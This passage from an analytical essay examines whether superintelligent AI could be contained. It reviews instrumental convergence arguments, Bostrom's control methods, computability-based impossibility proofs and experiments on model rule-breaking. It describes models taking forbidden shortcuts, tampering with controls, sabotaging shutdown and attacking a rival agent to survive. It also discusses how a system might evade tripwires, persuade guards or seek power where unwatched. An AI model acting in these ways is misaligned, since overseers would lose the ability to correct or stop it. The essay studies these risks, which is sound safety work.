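When an agent has more options or faces a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. The shutdown example is a case of the third bias, but that bias does not always favour survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Every plan except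 taking the safe option at once begins with pulling the trigger. If an agent with random desires commits to a plan in advance, it will therefore probably start by playing.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still unlikely to pick either.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis by comparing sets of options. If one position offers every option that another does, plus others, its best option is at least as good for any goal and better for some. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose that position, and may give something up or take some risk to get it.

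Being outside a container looks like such a position, because a system with no barrier around it could in principle do everything it could have done inside, and much else. This is an idealisation, since people might treat the system differently once it was out. But the argument supports premise 3 without assuming anything about the system's goals, provided that getting out takes few resources.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, and for these Tarsney shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, and the other nine share the rest equally. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome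 prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid it, to the second, where its chance of avoiding it is about 92 per cent. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 25 per cent chance instead of 11 per cent.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) criticise the claim that agents protect their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, roughly because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer wants it and so is not failing to pursue anything it wants. However, Bostrom's argument is about the time before the goal changes. A planner that wants there to be many paperclips next year, and expects a new goal to result in fewer, has a reason now to prevent the change.

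### Goals that come from training

Real systems do not get their goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the fact that goals are not random a central objection. A person's upbringing can make it very unlikely that they would rather rob an old lady than help her across the street, even though some rearrangement of the rewards would produce that preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes does not make such values any likelier. Thorstad thinks the same would apply to an AI with a reasonable capacity to learn values and reasonably good training.

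Thorstad also objects to predicting what agents will do by counting end states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of 97 states in which the agent only counts sheep. By the reasoning of the shutdown example, the best of the 100 end states is now in Dreamland 97 times in 100, so nearly every agent would go there willingly. Either this is right and the danger is easy to fix, or it is wrong because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, in which case the number of end states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

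The second answer is more plausible, and it weakens the theorem as a prediction about real systems. It weakens Bostrom's informal argument less, because that argument does not depend on counting states. A system whose goal is to compute digits of pi cannot compute any more once it stops running, however many ways there are to describe being switched off.

Thorstad also points out that a means can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help most people with most of their goals, yet few would rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things as well. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power even if this permanently disempowered humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument that a wide range of agents would do so. Premise 3 requires much less. A system that copied itself to a second computer to finish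 a job would be working against its limits without trying to rule anyone. Thorstad's critique therefore weakens the full case for catastrophe more than it weakens this premise.

Training could also make a system less likely to accept limits. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that seeking power often leads to results that people reward. If developers penalised power-seeking whenever they saw it, they might end up rewarding a system for seeking power discreetly, or only where nobody was watching closely. The goals that training produces are not random, but that is reassuring only if training reliably favours goals that make a system accept limits.

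### What models do when a rule is in the way

Experiments can test whether models break rules when doing so helps with a task. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one job, a team is about to run out of credits for cloud services. The model can scale the services down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

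The models took the shortcut or tampered with a control in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. When the official procedure worked and the rules clearly forbade the shortcut, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers made it impossible to finish the job by the official procedure, the number rose to 37 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the models used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it did not help with the job.

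This roughly fits instrumental convergence, since the models broke rules mostly when the rules kept them from completing the task. In most of the cases the researchers reviewed, the model had tried the official route first. But the experiment does not show that models with very different final goals all seek the same means, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. Even when the official route was blocked, the models took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five.

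Earlier results were more dramatic but harder to interpret. In 2025 researchers reported that models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working on simple maths problems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that a follow-up analysis found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour. A model told both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown may give priority to the wrong instruction.

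*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) also found that wording had a large effect. In a simulation where two agents were running out of energy, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. Four other models never attacked under either wording. A general drive to survive should not depend so much on the model or on one word in the prompt.

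### What greater capability adds

Any system that plans towards a goal can have an incentive to get round a limit, even if it is well below human level. Bostrom gives one reason why this incentive might matter more in a superintelligence: a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which means would serve its goals. A weak system might never work out that its operators could switch it off, or that this would affect its task.

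The chance of success probably matters more. Suppose a system can achieve 60 per cent of what it wants by staying within its limits. If it tries to escape them, it will achieve everything if it succeeds, but nothing if it fails, because people will shut it down. Trying is the better option only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. A system with a 10 per cent chance would therefore stay within its limits, while one with the same goal and a 90 per cent chance would try to escape.

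Gallow doubts the common claim that gaining power would have smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence, because what counts as a drawback depends on what an agent wants. This is a fair point about drawbacks such as effort or a dislike of breaking rules. But the chance of failing also depends on ability, and for any given barrier that chance should fall as the system becomes more capable.

Greater capability can also make cooperation more attractive. If the system in the example could achieve 95 per cent of its goal within its limits, trying to escape would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 95 per cent. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues left the official route open, the models finished almost 99 per cent of the jobs and seldom broke the rules. A more capable system could finish more jobs by permitted means. The effect of capability therefore depends partly on whether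 it improves permitted or forbidden means faster, and on how much more people ask of the system as it improves.

Tarsney's analysis suggests one way superintelligence could differ from human-level AI. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, which is the best possible position for every goal. It would not face the trade-offs that make weaker agents hard to predict. If a superintelligence had a good chance of getting close to that position, most goals would give it a reason to try, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up a lot to try. An AGI among many rivals of similar strength would have no such chance, so we could predict much less about its behaviour from instrumental convergence.

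Good behaviour in tests would not show that a system had permanently accepted its limits. A system that cooperated only because it expected resistance to fail would behave the same way until it expected resistance to succeed.

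## What it means to call a system uncontainable

If a system would resist its limits as soon as it expected to succeed, people are safe only while those limits would make resistance fail. Premise 4 is that no practical limit could make a superintelligence's resistance fail, and this is what writers usually mean when they call such a system uncontainable. The word has at least four other meanings, some of which apply to programs that nobody fears.

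### Bostrom's two kinds of control

Bostrom compares the makers of a superintelligence to an employer who cannot be sure that an employee will act in the employer's interest. In *Superintelligence*, he divides the remedies into two families. Capability control limits what the AI can do, so that it poses no threat "whatever its motivations might be", as Danaher (2014) puts it in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6*. Motivation selection tries to give the AI motives that make it safe without such limits. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists four methods in each family.

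The methods of capability control are boxing, stunting, tripwires and incentives. Boxing restricts an AI's contact with the outside world, for example by giving it no robot arms or internet connection. Stunting weakens the AI by running it on slow hardware or withholding data. Tripwires are tests, unknown to the AI, that shut it down if its behaviour or abilities exceed a set limit. Incentives give the AI reasons to cooperate, such as rewards that only people can give.

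All four methods have weaknesses. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that a boxed AI must interact with the world to be useful, and that an AI stunted enough to be safe may be too weak to be worth running. A strong AI might also infer a lot from limited data. Tripwires fail if the AI recognises the test. Alfonseca and colleagues note that incentives may fail because an AI might not trust people to notice that it had earned the reward, or to deliver it.

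Motivation selection includes programming ethical rules directly into an AI, teaching it to keep its activities within narrow bounds, and giving it a procedure for working out better moral rules than its makers could write. The last method is to enhance something already benign, such as a human brain.

Boxing, stunting and tripwires all count as containment because they limit an AI whatever its goals are. Bostrom groups incentives with them, but incentives fit less well because they restrain only an AI that cares about the reward offered.

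### Five claims

Someone who calls a superintelligence uncontainable could be making any of these claims:

- Logical: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is safe to run.
- Practical: no barrier that people can build would reliably hold the system.
- Conditional on use: people could hold the system if they sealed it off, but it would then be useless, because any output they act on reaches the world.
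- Social: people would choose to release it.
- After the fact: once the system was out, people could not recall it.

Alfonseca and colleagues make the logical claim that no algorithm can contain every possible program. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. They argue that an algorithm that could do this for every program would also have to solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable. A claim of this kind needs a proof, and refuting it requires finding an error in the proof or in the assumptions that connect it to real machines.

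Even if the logical claim is true, a particular program may be easy to check. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example of a fixed tic-tac-toe program, whose source code people can verify completely. The definition also requires that a container never stop anything harmless, so one that stopped everything harmful but also some harmless things would not count as containment in this sense.

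The practical claim covers every barrier that people might build, including those nobody has invented yet. A single barrier that held a superintelligence against determined attempts to get out would refute the claim, but nothing could establish it as conclusively. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, says that "impossible" can mean either a mathematical proof from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that". People who make the practical claim usually mean the second. That is weaker than a proof, but it is still evidence if many competent people have looked for a way.

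*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that superintelligence alone would not guarantee a fast escape. The system would have to find a flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before people responded. Whether it could do these things would depend on how the particular barrier was built. Evidence for the practical claim therefore has to come largely from studying real barriers and how they fail.

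The word "reliably" also needs a time limit. Yampolskiy holds that every security system eventually fails, which is probably true, but without a time limit that would make everything uncontainable. A barrier with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If a hundred laboratories each had such a barrier, and the barriers failed independently, the chance that all of them would last one year would also be 37 per cent. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* similarly says that people would have to contain superintelligence forever, and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part.

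A system that nobody uses is much easier to contain. People could put it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and never read its output. Alfonseca and colleagues object that this would give up the enormous benefits that a superintelligence might bring. Yampolskiy cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless".

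Even a system that only produces text can have large effects, because users act on what they read, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. This is trivially true when, for example, engineers use a system's advice to build a bridge. The serious version of the claim is that any output useful enough to justify building the system would also give it enough influence to do great harm.

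A useful output that carried very little influence would be evidence against this claim. Suppose people ask a sealed system only for proofs of mathematical statements that they choose. A simple program checks each proof, deletes it and reports only whether it was valid. If the checker has no flaw that a proof could exploit, the system can influence people only through whether it supplies a valid proof. People would still learn that some of their conjectures were true, but they could not use a system restricted in this way to run a hospital. The claim may therefore be false for some jobs and true for others.

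People might also open the container themselves. Operators can give a system broad access because this makes it more useful or convenient, and the system then has no need to escape. Whether they would do so depends on institutions and commercial pressure, and the best evidence is how they treat the systems they already have. It need not depend on the system's capability, since a company can give a mediocre program access to its bank account. But if the system persuades its operators to release it, the failure is a practical one, because the operators are part of the barrier and the system has got past them.

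People could not recall a system if, after the barrier had failed, they could not find and disable enough copies of it without more expense or disruption than they would accept. *Superintelligence 13* quotes a review by the science writer Brian Clegg, who suggests shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. That might stop a system in one building, but it would not stop copies in several countries.

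### Yampolskiy's terms

Yampolskiy uses "uncontainability" for something close to the practical claim. *On Controllability of AI* lists it among 15 problems from safety research as evidence that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy judges boxing unlikely to succeed and concludes that powerful AI systems are uncontainable. He relies mostly on expert opinion, including a remark in one paper that most researchers seem to think confinement is impossible to maintain. He also cites the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, but notes that it applies only to arbitrary programs.

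Uncontrollability is a broader idea than uncontainability. For Yampolskiy, the control problem is how humanity can stay safely in charge while benefiting from a superior intelligence. *On Controllability of AI* describes a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull over safely. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because a workout would be good for them.

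None of these kinds of control is a barrier. A sealed system that ignores every order is contained but not controlled. A system that obeys every order but could break through any barrier is uncontainable, although people control it as long as it obeys.

Yampolskiy argues for unverifiability, the claim that people can never be completely certain that a proof, a program or an agent is free of errors. A system might be safe even if nobody could prove it, and people would want to contain a system largely because they could not verify it.

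Yampolskiy argues that people cannot have both safety and control with 100 per cent certainty, and that anything less is not enough when human survival is at stake. No barrier could meet that standard, because every barrier has some chance of failing. The claim that a system is uncontainable in practice is only interesting if it means that barriers would fail often enough to matter.

The similar phrase "cognitive uncontainability" has a different meaning. Yudkowsky (2015), in an entry of that name on the website Arbital, applies it to an agent whose possible strategies people cannot all hold in their minds. Yampolskiy treats this as another name for unpredictability. In the Arbital entry's example, people in the 11th century who want to cool a house might understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but they could not tell from a sketch that an air conditioner would work. An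 agent can also be unpredictable without being more capable overall, if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to think about.

Unpredictability makes barriers harder to design, because people cannot specifically block an escape route they have not thought of. But a thick wall blocks many routes that nobody has listed, so an unpredictable system is not necessarily uncontainable.

### Uncontainable does not mean misaligned

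Babies cannot restrain their parents, but they mostly do not need to, because their parents want to look after them. Yampolskiy uses this example to show that a weaker party can be safe without being in control. He quotes the AI researchers Everitt and Hutter, who conclude that greater intelligence is no threat as long as a system strives only to help people achieve their own goals. Yampolskiy is less comfortable with this outcome, because humanity would be looked after but no longer in charge.

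A misaligned system can be easy to contain. A spam filter that deletes every message has a badly wrong target, but its owner can switch it off.

If a system is uncontainable, safety depends entirely on the system being aligned at the start and staying aligned. Yampolskiy points out that two identical copies of a person would begin to develop different values as soon as they had different experiences, and that an AI's values could drift away from people's in a similar way. A working container would give people some time to notice the drift and correct it.

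### Four hard cases

The chess program Stockfish 17 is far better at chess than any person. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that people cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky notes that even a novice who cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board knows that it will not reach out and tip the board over. Stockfish is useful and needs no special barrier to contain it, because it chooses only among chess moves. Yet nobody could recall every copy, because they are on computers all over the world.

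A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine through security flaws, is easy to contain but hard to recall. Removing every copy can take years, even though the worm has no general intelligence. Researchers can still study one on an isolated computer without it escaping, because it cannot find a way out that its author did not program. Outside the laboratory, it cannot develop a new way to spread once people close the flaw it relies on.

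Suppose people seal a superintelligence in a box that lets no output through. It might be able to outwit anyone, but it has no way to influence them. It stays contained as long as the seal holds and people leave it alone, but they get nothing from it. They would have to open some channel even to learn whether it had solved a problem. The seal might also fail, because every computer is part of the physical world. Arbital raises the possibility that a program could use its own transistors to make a radio.

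The hardest case is a superintelligence that could leave but has no wish to. It is still uncontainable, because containment depends on whether the barrier would hold if the system tried to leave. A door with a broken lock is likewise insecure even if nobody has ever pushed it. Only the system's motives keep it in place, so its good behaviour is no evidence that the barrier is strong.

| System | Broad ability | Contact with the world | Capability gap | Would a barrier hold it during use? |
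|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | Little | Only at chess | Yes |
| Computer worm | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sealed superintelligence | Yes | No | Yes | Nobody can use it |
| Superintelligence able to leave | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if it tried to leave |

A system is uncontainable only if it has all three properties. Its abilities have to cover the ways round the barrier, though not every human skill. An AI that was superb at finding software flaws and poor at everything else might get through a software barrier, but not past a locked door with a guard. The system also needs some contact with the world, or it would have nothing to work on. Without a capability gap, some systems would still escape, as some prisoners do, but barriers would mostly hold.

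These properties may not be sufficient. The last case assumes that the superintelligence can leave, but premise 4 needs an argument that a real one could.

From here on, "uncontainable" means that people cannot in practice contain a system while using it for the work that justified building it. Being able to seal the system off permanently does not refute this claim, because a sealed system cannot do that work. If a company gives its system unrestricted access for convenience, that does not confirm the claim, but it is evidence for the claim if a system persuades capable guards to release it. Whether a system is containable also depends on its job. People might be able to contain a superintelligence that only proved theorems, but not the same system if they asked it to run a company.

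## Whether computability theory proves containment impossible

Most arguments that people could not contain a superintelligence rest on judgements about how good the barriers would be. Alfonseca and colleagues instead gave a mathematical proof that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe to run, based on a 1930s result about what computers can work out. If that proof also covered real machines, premise 4 would hold whatever barriers people invented.

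### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards from 1 with no instruction to stop. It can be hard to tell which a program will do. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is false. Running the program may not settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

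The halting problem is to find an algorithm that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program would stop on that input. The standard way to make this precise comes from *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936), which compares a person doing a calculation to a simple imaginary machine. The machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, much as an ordinary computer can run any software.

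No algorithm solves the halting problem. Suppose someone had one, called Halt. They could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If Halt outputs "stops", the contrary program runs forever, and if Halt outputs "runs forever", the contrary program stops. When the contrary program receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt is wrong about at least one program and doesn't solve the halting problem.

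### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output, R(D). They split containment between two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if not. Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it if Harm returns "false".

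The proof shows that no algorithm can compute Harm for every program and input:

1. Take any Turing machine T and any input I.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm(T, I), that first runs T on I. If that run ever finishes, the program executes HarmHumans(), a command that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine only manipulates symbols on its tape. HaltHarm(T, I) therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I.
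4. An algorithm for Harm could say whether HaltHarm(T, I) harms people, and so whether T stops on I.
5. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no algorithm for Harm.

If T is the program that looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, for example, Harm would have to settle the conjecture.

None of these steps involves superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues bring it in only by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that its possible inputs include every program such a machine could run, and that its programming language contains at least one command that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

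The 2021 journal version keeps the theorem and proof, but Alfonseca and colleagues interpret them more carefully. They now say that "total" containment is impossible. They add that the halting problem does not make every program unpredictable, and that an approximate checker might have an error rate as small as people like, though never zero. The abstract's wording is stronger, however. It calls the simulations that strict containment needs "impossible" in practice, where the preprint called them "infeasible".

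### All programs and one program

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but containing a superintelligence requires being right about only one program, or a few. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what this program will do, although a careless reading of the theorem would suggest that this is impossible.

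Strictly speaking, a single case is never undecidable. The program either harms people on a given input or it does not, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. People may not know which of the two is right, but the theorem does not show that they can never find out.

Yampolskiy studies the worst case because he wants to know what it would take to solve the control problem fully, and he compares this with cryptography. A cipher does have to withstand the worst attack anyone can think of. But cryptographers consider the worst attack on a cipher they have chosen, and are not troubled by the countless bad ciphers that exist. The theorem is about the worst program among all possible programs, most of which nobody would want to run.

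The added assumption does not close this gap, because it concerns only what a superintelligence *can* do. Alfonseca and colleagues support it with Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, working under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. Suppose a manager tells a clerk with these tools to search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and to hit a colleague on finding one. The clerk could do the search and still refuse to hit anyone. Similarly, a superintelligence might be able to simulate every program and yet never give the harmful command. The theorem would apply to that particular system only if the system actually did harm whenever a simulated program of the right kind stopped.

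The clerk example also shows that the proof has little to do with superintelligence. Its main steps apply to any general-purpose programming language that contains a harmful command, so they cover payroll software and human-level AI too. Alfonseca and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that people use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified in practice for a superintelligence. They may be right, but since the theorem applies equally to phones, the reasons would have to come from what a superintelligence can do.

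### Refusing what nobody can clear

A checker can err by approving a harmful program or by refusing a harmless one. The definition of containment forbids both. If people will accept unnecessary refusals, the problem becomes much easier. In the proof, HarmHumans() is the only harmful command, so a checker could refuse every program whose text contains it and approve the rest. This checker would always finish, and if programs could not rewrite themselves, it would never approve a harmful one. It would refuse some harmless programs, such as one that contains the command but never reaches it.

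The same idea deals with a worry in the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. In it, Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's co-authors, says that people might not be able to tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it, which would make the algorithm "unusable". A deadline removes the uncertainty, because if the checker has not cleared a program within an hour, people do not run it.

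Some working systems already admit only programs they can prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one such system, a verifier for programs that extend the core of an operating system. The share of safe programs that a cautious checker rejects depends on the programs. In one experiment, Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language, and methods that never wrongly approve a program cleared 98.2 per cent of them. A cruder test, applied to simple models of machines, admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

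People can also let a program run and block the harmful command if it comes up, without having to predict whether it will. HaltHarm would then be harmless whether or not T ever stopped. The function Control cannot do this, because it must allow or forbid the whole run in advance. Outside the proof, blocking works only if people or their tools can recognise a harmful step before it takes effect, and harm is seldom obvious. An order for a common chemical may be harmless by itself but part of a poisoning when combined with three other orders.

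### Finite machines and time limits

Turing machines have an unlimited tape, but real computers have finite memory and so a finite number of possible states. If a computer receives no new input, makes no random choices and is still running after more steps than it has states, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. The halting problem for a finite machine is therefore solvable in principle.

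This does not help much in practice. A program with 1,000 bits of memory, enough for about 125 letters of text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible states, so it could run for longer than anyone could wait before repeating one.

A time limit is more useful. If a program may run for only an hour, people can run a copy in isolation for an hour and see whether it gives the forbidden command. Pérez-Acle proves that no method can always be much faster than this. For any checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before the hour is up, its answer about that program will be wrong. Any checker must therefore sometimes take almost the whole hour, make a mistake or give no answer.

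However, limiting a program's running time does not limit its consequences. A program could send one email in its first second and then stop, and the recipient might act on the email for years. A test on a copy would reveal the email but not its effects. To predict those, people would need to simulate the recipient, and perhaps much of the outside world. Alfonseca and colleagues make the state of the world part of the input for this reason. The need to simulate the world is a serious obstacle to predicting harm, but it would remain one even if somebody could solve the halting problem.

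### Harm, intelligence and Rice's theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that extends the halting problem to many other questions. It concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input, regardless of how the code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has it. For instance, no algorithm can tell for every program whether that program accepts exactly one password. But an algorithm can easily tell whether a program's text is longer than 100 lines, because that is a property of the text, not of what the program computes.

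Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, and harm may not be one of them. The output "open valve 3" may water a garden at one site and release poison gas at another, so whether a program does harm can depend on where it runs. Alfonseca and colleagues can reply that the site is part of the input D. That works if there is also a fixed rule for which outputs do harm in which states of the world. Rice's theorem then applies, but nobody has such a rule. Predicting harm without one is presumably even harder, but for reasons other than Rice's theorem.

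The proof with HaltHarm does not need Rice's theorem, because it assumes a command that always does harm. The theorem matters more for the paper's second conclusion, that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is undecidable too. This conclusion is weaker, because intelligence depends partly on speed and Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes. Two programs can compute exactly the same answers even if one takes a second and the other a billion years. People also don't need a test that works for every possible program. They found out that AlphaGo was superhuman by watching it beat the best players.

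Building on the work of Alfonseca and colleagues, Fox (2024) developed a more general formal theory of the traits people might want in a machine, such as being intelligent, contained or moral. He found that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. Such traits may still be undecidable, but showing this needs a separate argument.

### Formal verification

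If the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, people could try to do so with formal verification, which proves from a program's code that it meets a written specification. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this answer. They say that the techniques work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take the whole state of the world as its input. They argue that if people restricted it enough to verify it, it could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

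The point about the language is mistaken. People can write programs that nobody can analyse in a general-purpose language, but they don't have to. CSER notes that researchers have proved that an operating system, which is far from a toy, was implemented correctly. Long proofs are also less of an obstacle than they were in 2021, now that a mathematician working with Claude has produced a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

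The point about the world is much stronger. A proof about an operating system shows that the code meets its specification, but not that users will do nothing terrible with the computer. A comparable proof for an AI that fights epidemics would need a specification that defined harm to people and an accurate model of how people and viruses behave. A trained network poses another problem because nobody wrote it line by line with a proof in mind.

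But people could try to contain an AI by verifying the container rather than the AI, for instance by proving that the container's software lets through only messages of an approved form. That software can be small and simple even if the AI is enormous. The proof would be about what the container does with each message, so it would not require predicting which messages the AI will send. The halting problem does not rule out such a proof. The proof would still depend on the hardware behaving as the specification assumes, and it would not show that the approved messages were harmless.

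### Busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues use a competition among tiny programs to show how hard such questions become in practice. A Turing machine's states are roughly the entries in its table of rules, and a machine with five states and two symbols needs just ten rules. The busy beaver is the machine that leaves the most symbols on its tape, among all machines with a given number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop. A related number, S(n), is the greatest number of steps that any such machine with n states takes. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because any machine with n states that was still running after S(n) steps would never stop.

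In 2021 the exact answers were known only for machines with fewer than five states. About 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that if people could not settle whether machines this small ever stop, they could hardly expect to settle whether a superintelligence would do harm.

People have since worked out whether every five-state machine halts. In the spring of 2024 an online group, most of whose members had no academic post, released a proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works. There are more than 16 trillion possible five-state machines, but the group only needed to check 181,385,789 of them. They wrote methods that each settle a large family of machines, which left 13 that needed individual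 proofs. One of these starts repeating a pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The result is S(5) = 47,176,870, a value that, according to a 1990 prediction, nobody would ever prove.

So a problem can be undecidable in general even if people can settle every case of a given size. The journal version of the paper likewise says that undecidability does not rule out an answer for a given n, but that the methods must become more complex without limit as n grows.

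The problem is already much harder for six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed it as unsolved in November 2026. Settling whether one six-state machine, called Antihydra, ever stops requires solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about whole numbers. The 2021 paper gave a record of more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps for a six-state machine that stops. The record from June 2025 is so large that writing it out in standard notation is physically impossible, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025).

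Small machines can also encode famous questions, several of which Blanchard and colleagues list:

| States | The machine stops only if | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Goldbach's conjecture is false | Open |
| 230 | The standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other | Those axioms cannot prove that it runs forever, if they are consistent |
| 744 | The Riemann hypothesis is false | Settled: it never stops |

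As with the Goldbach machine, nobody knew whether the machine with 744 states would ever stop until November 2026, when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that it runs forever. In a post on a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that 230 states are enough for a machine that stops only if ZFC, the usual set of axioms for mathematics, is inconsistent. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so if it is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine never stops. Almost every mathematician believes the machine never will.

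This qualifies the reply that people only need to understand one program, because a given proof system can be unable to settle what a particular program does. But a program's size is a poor guide to whether it is one of these. A million-line program that prints a fixed text is easier to predict than the six-state Antihydra. Whether people can settle what a superintelligence would do depends on how it works and how its makers designed it, and the busy beaver competition provides no evidence about either.

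### Later impossibility results

Several later papers use the same mathematics. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume that people have a "judge", a program that takes an AI's input and output and correctly determines whether the output is acceptable. They prove that, even with a judge, no algorithm can decide for every AI whether all its outputs would be acceptable.

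Melo and colleagues propose building only systems that are certain to stop. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always stops, and people could in principle run the judge on its response to every possible input. That isn't feasible, because a 600-character message takes up about 4,800 bits, which allows for roughly 10¹⁴⁴⁵ different messages. They therefore suggest filtering the outputs instead, with the system replacing any output the judge rejects with a harmless one. An agent that calls the network repeatedly might never stop, so they would add a counter that forces it to finish.

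This filter works like a monitor that blocks harmful commands, and with a perfect judge it would contain a system of any intelligence. The real barrier is therefore obtaining such a judge, which Melo and colleagues assume we have, rather than undecidability. They also stress that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the problem remains even if machines are finite. He grants that people can check any one finite system by exhaustive search, though this may take impossibly long. But no algorithm can certify a property across *all* possible finite systems. He thinks an AGI needs that broader guarantee because it might rewrite itself into any of them.

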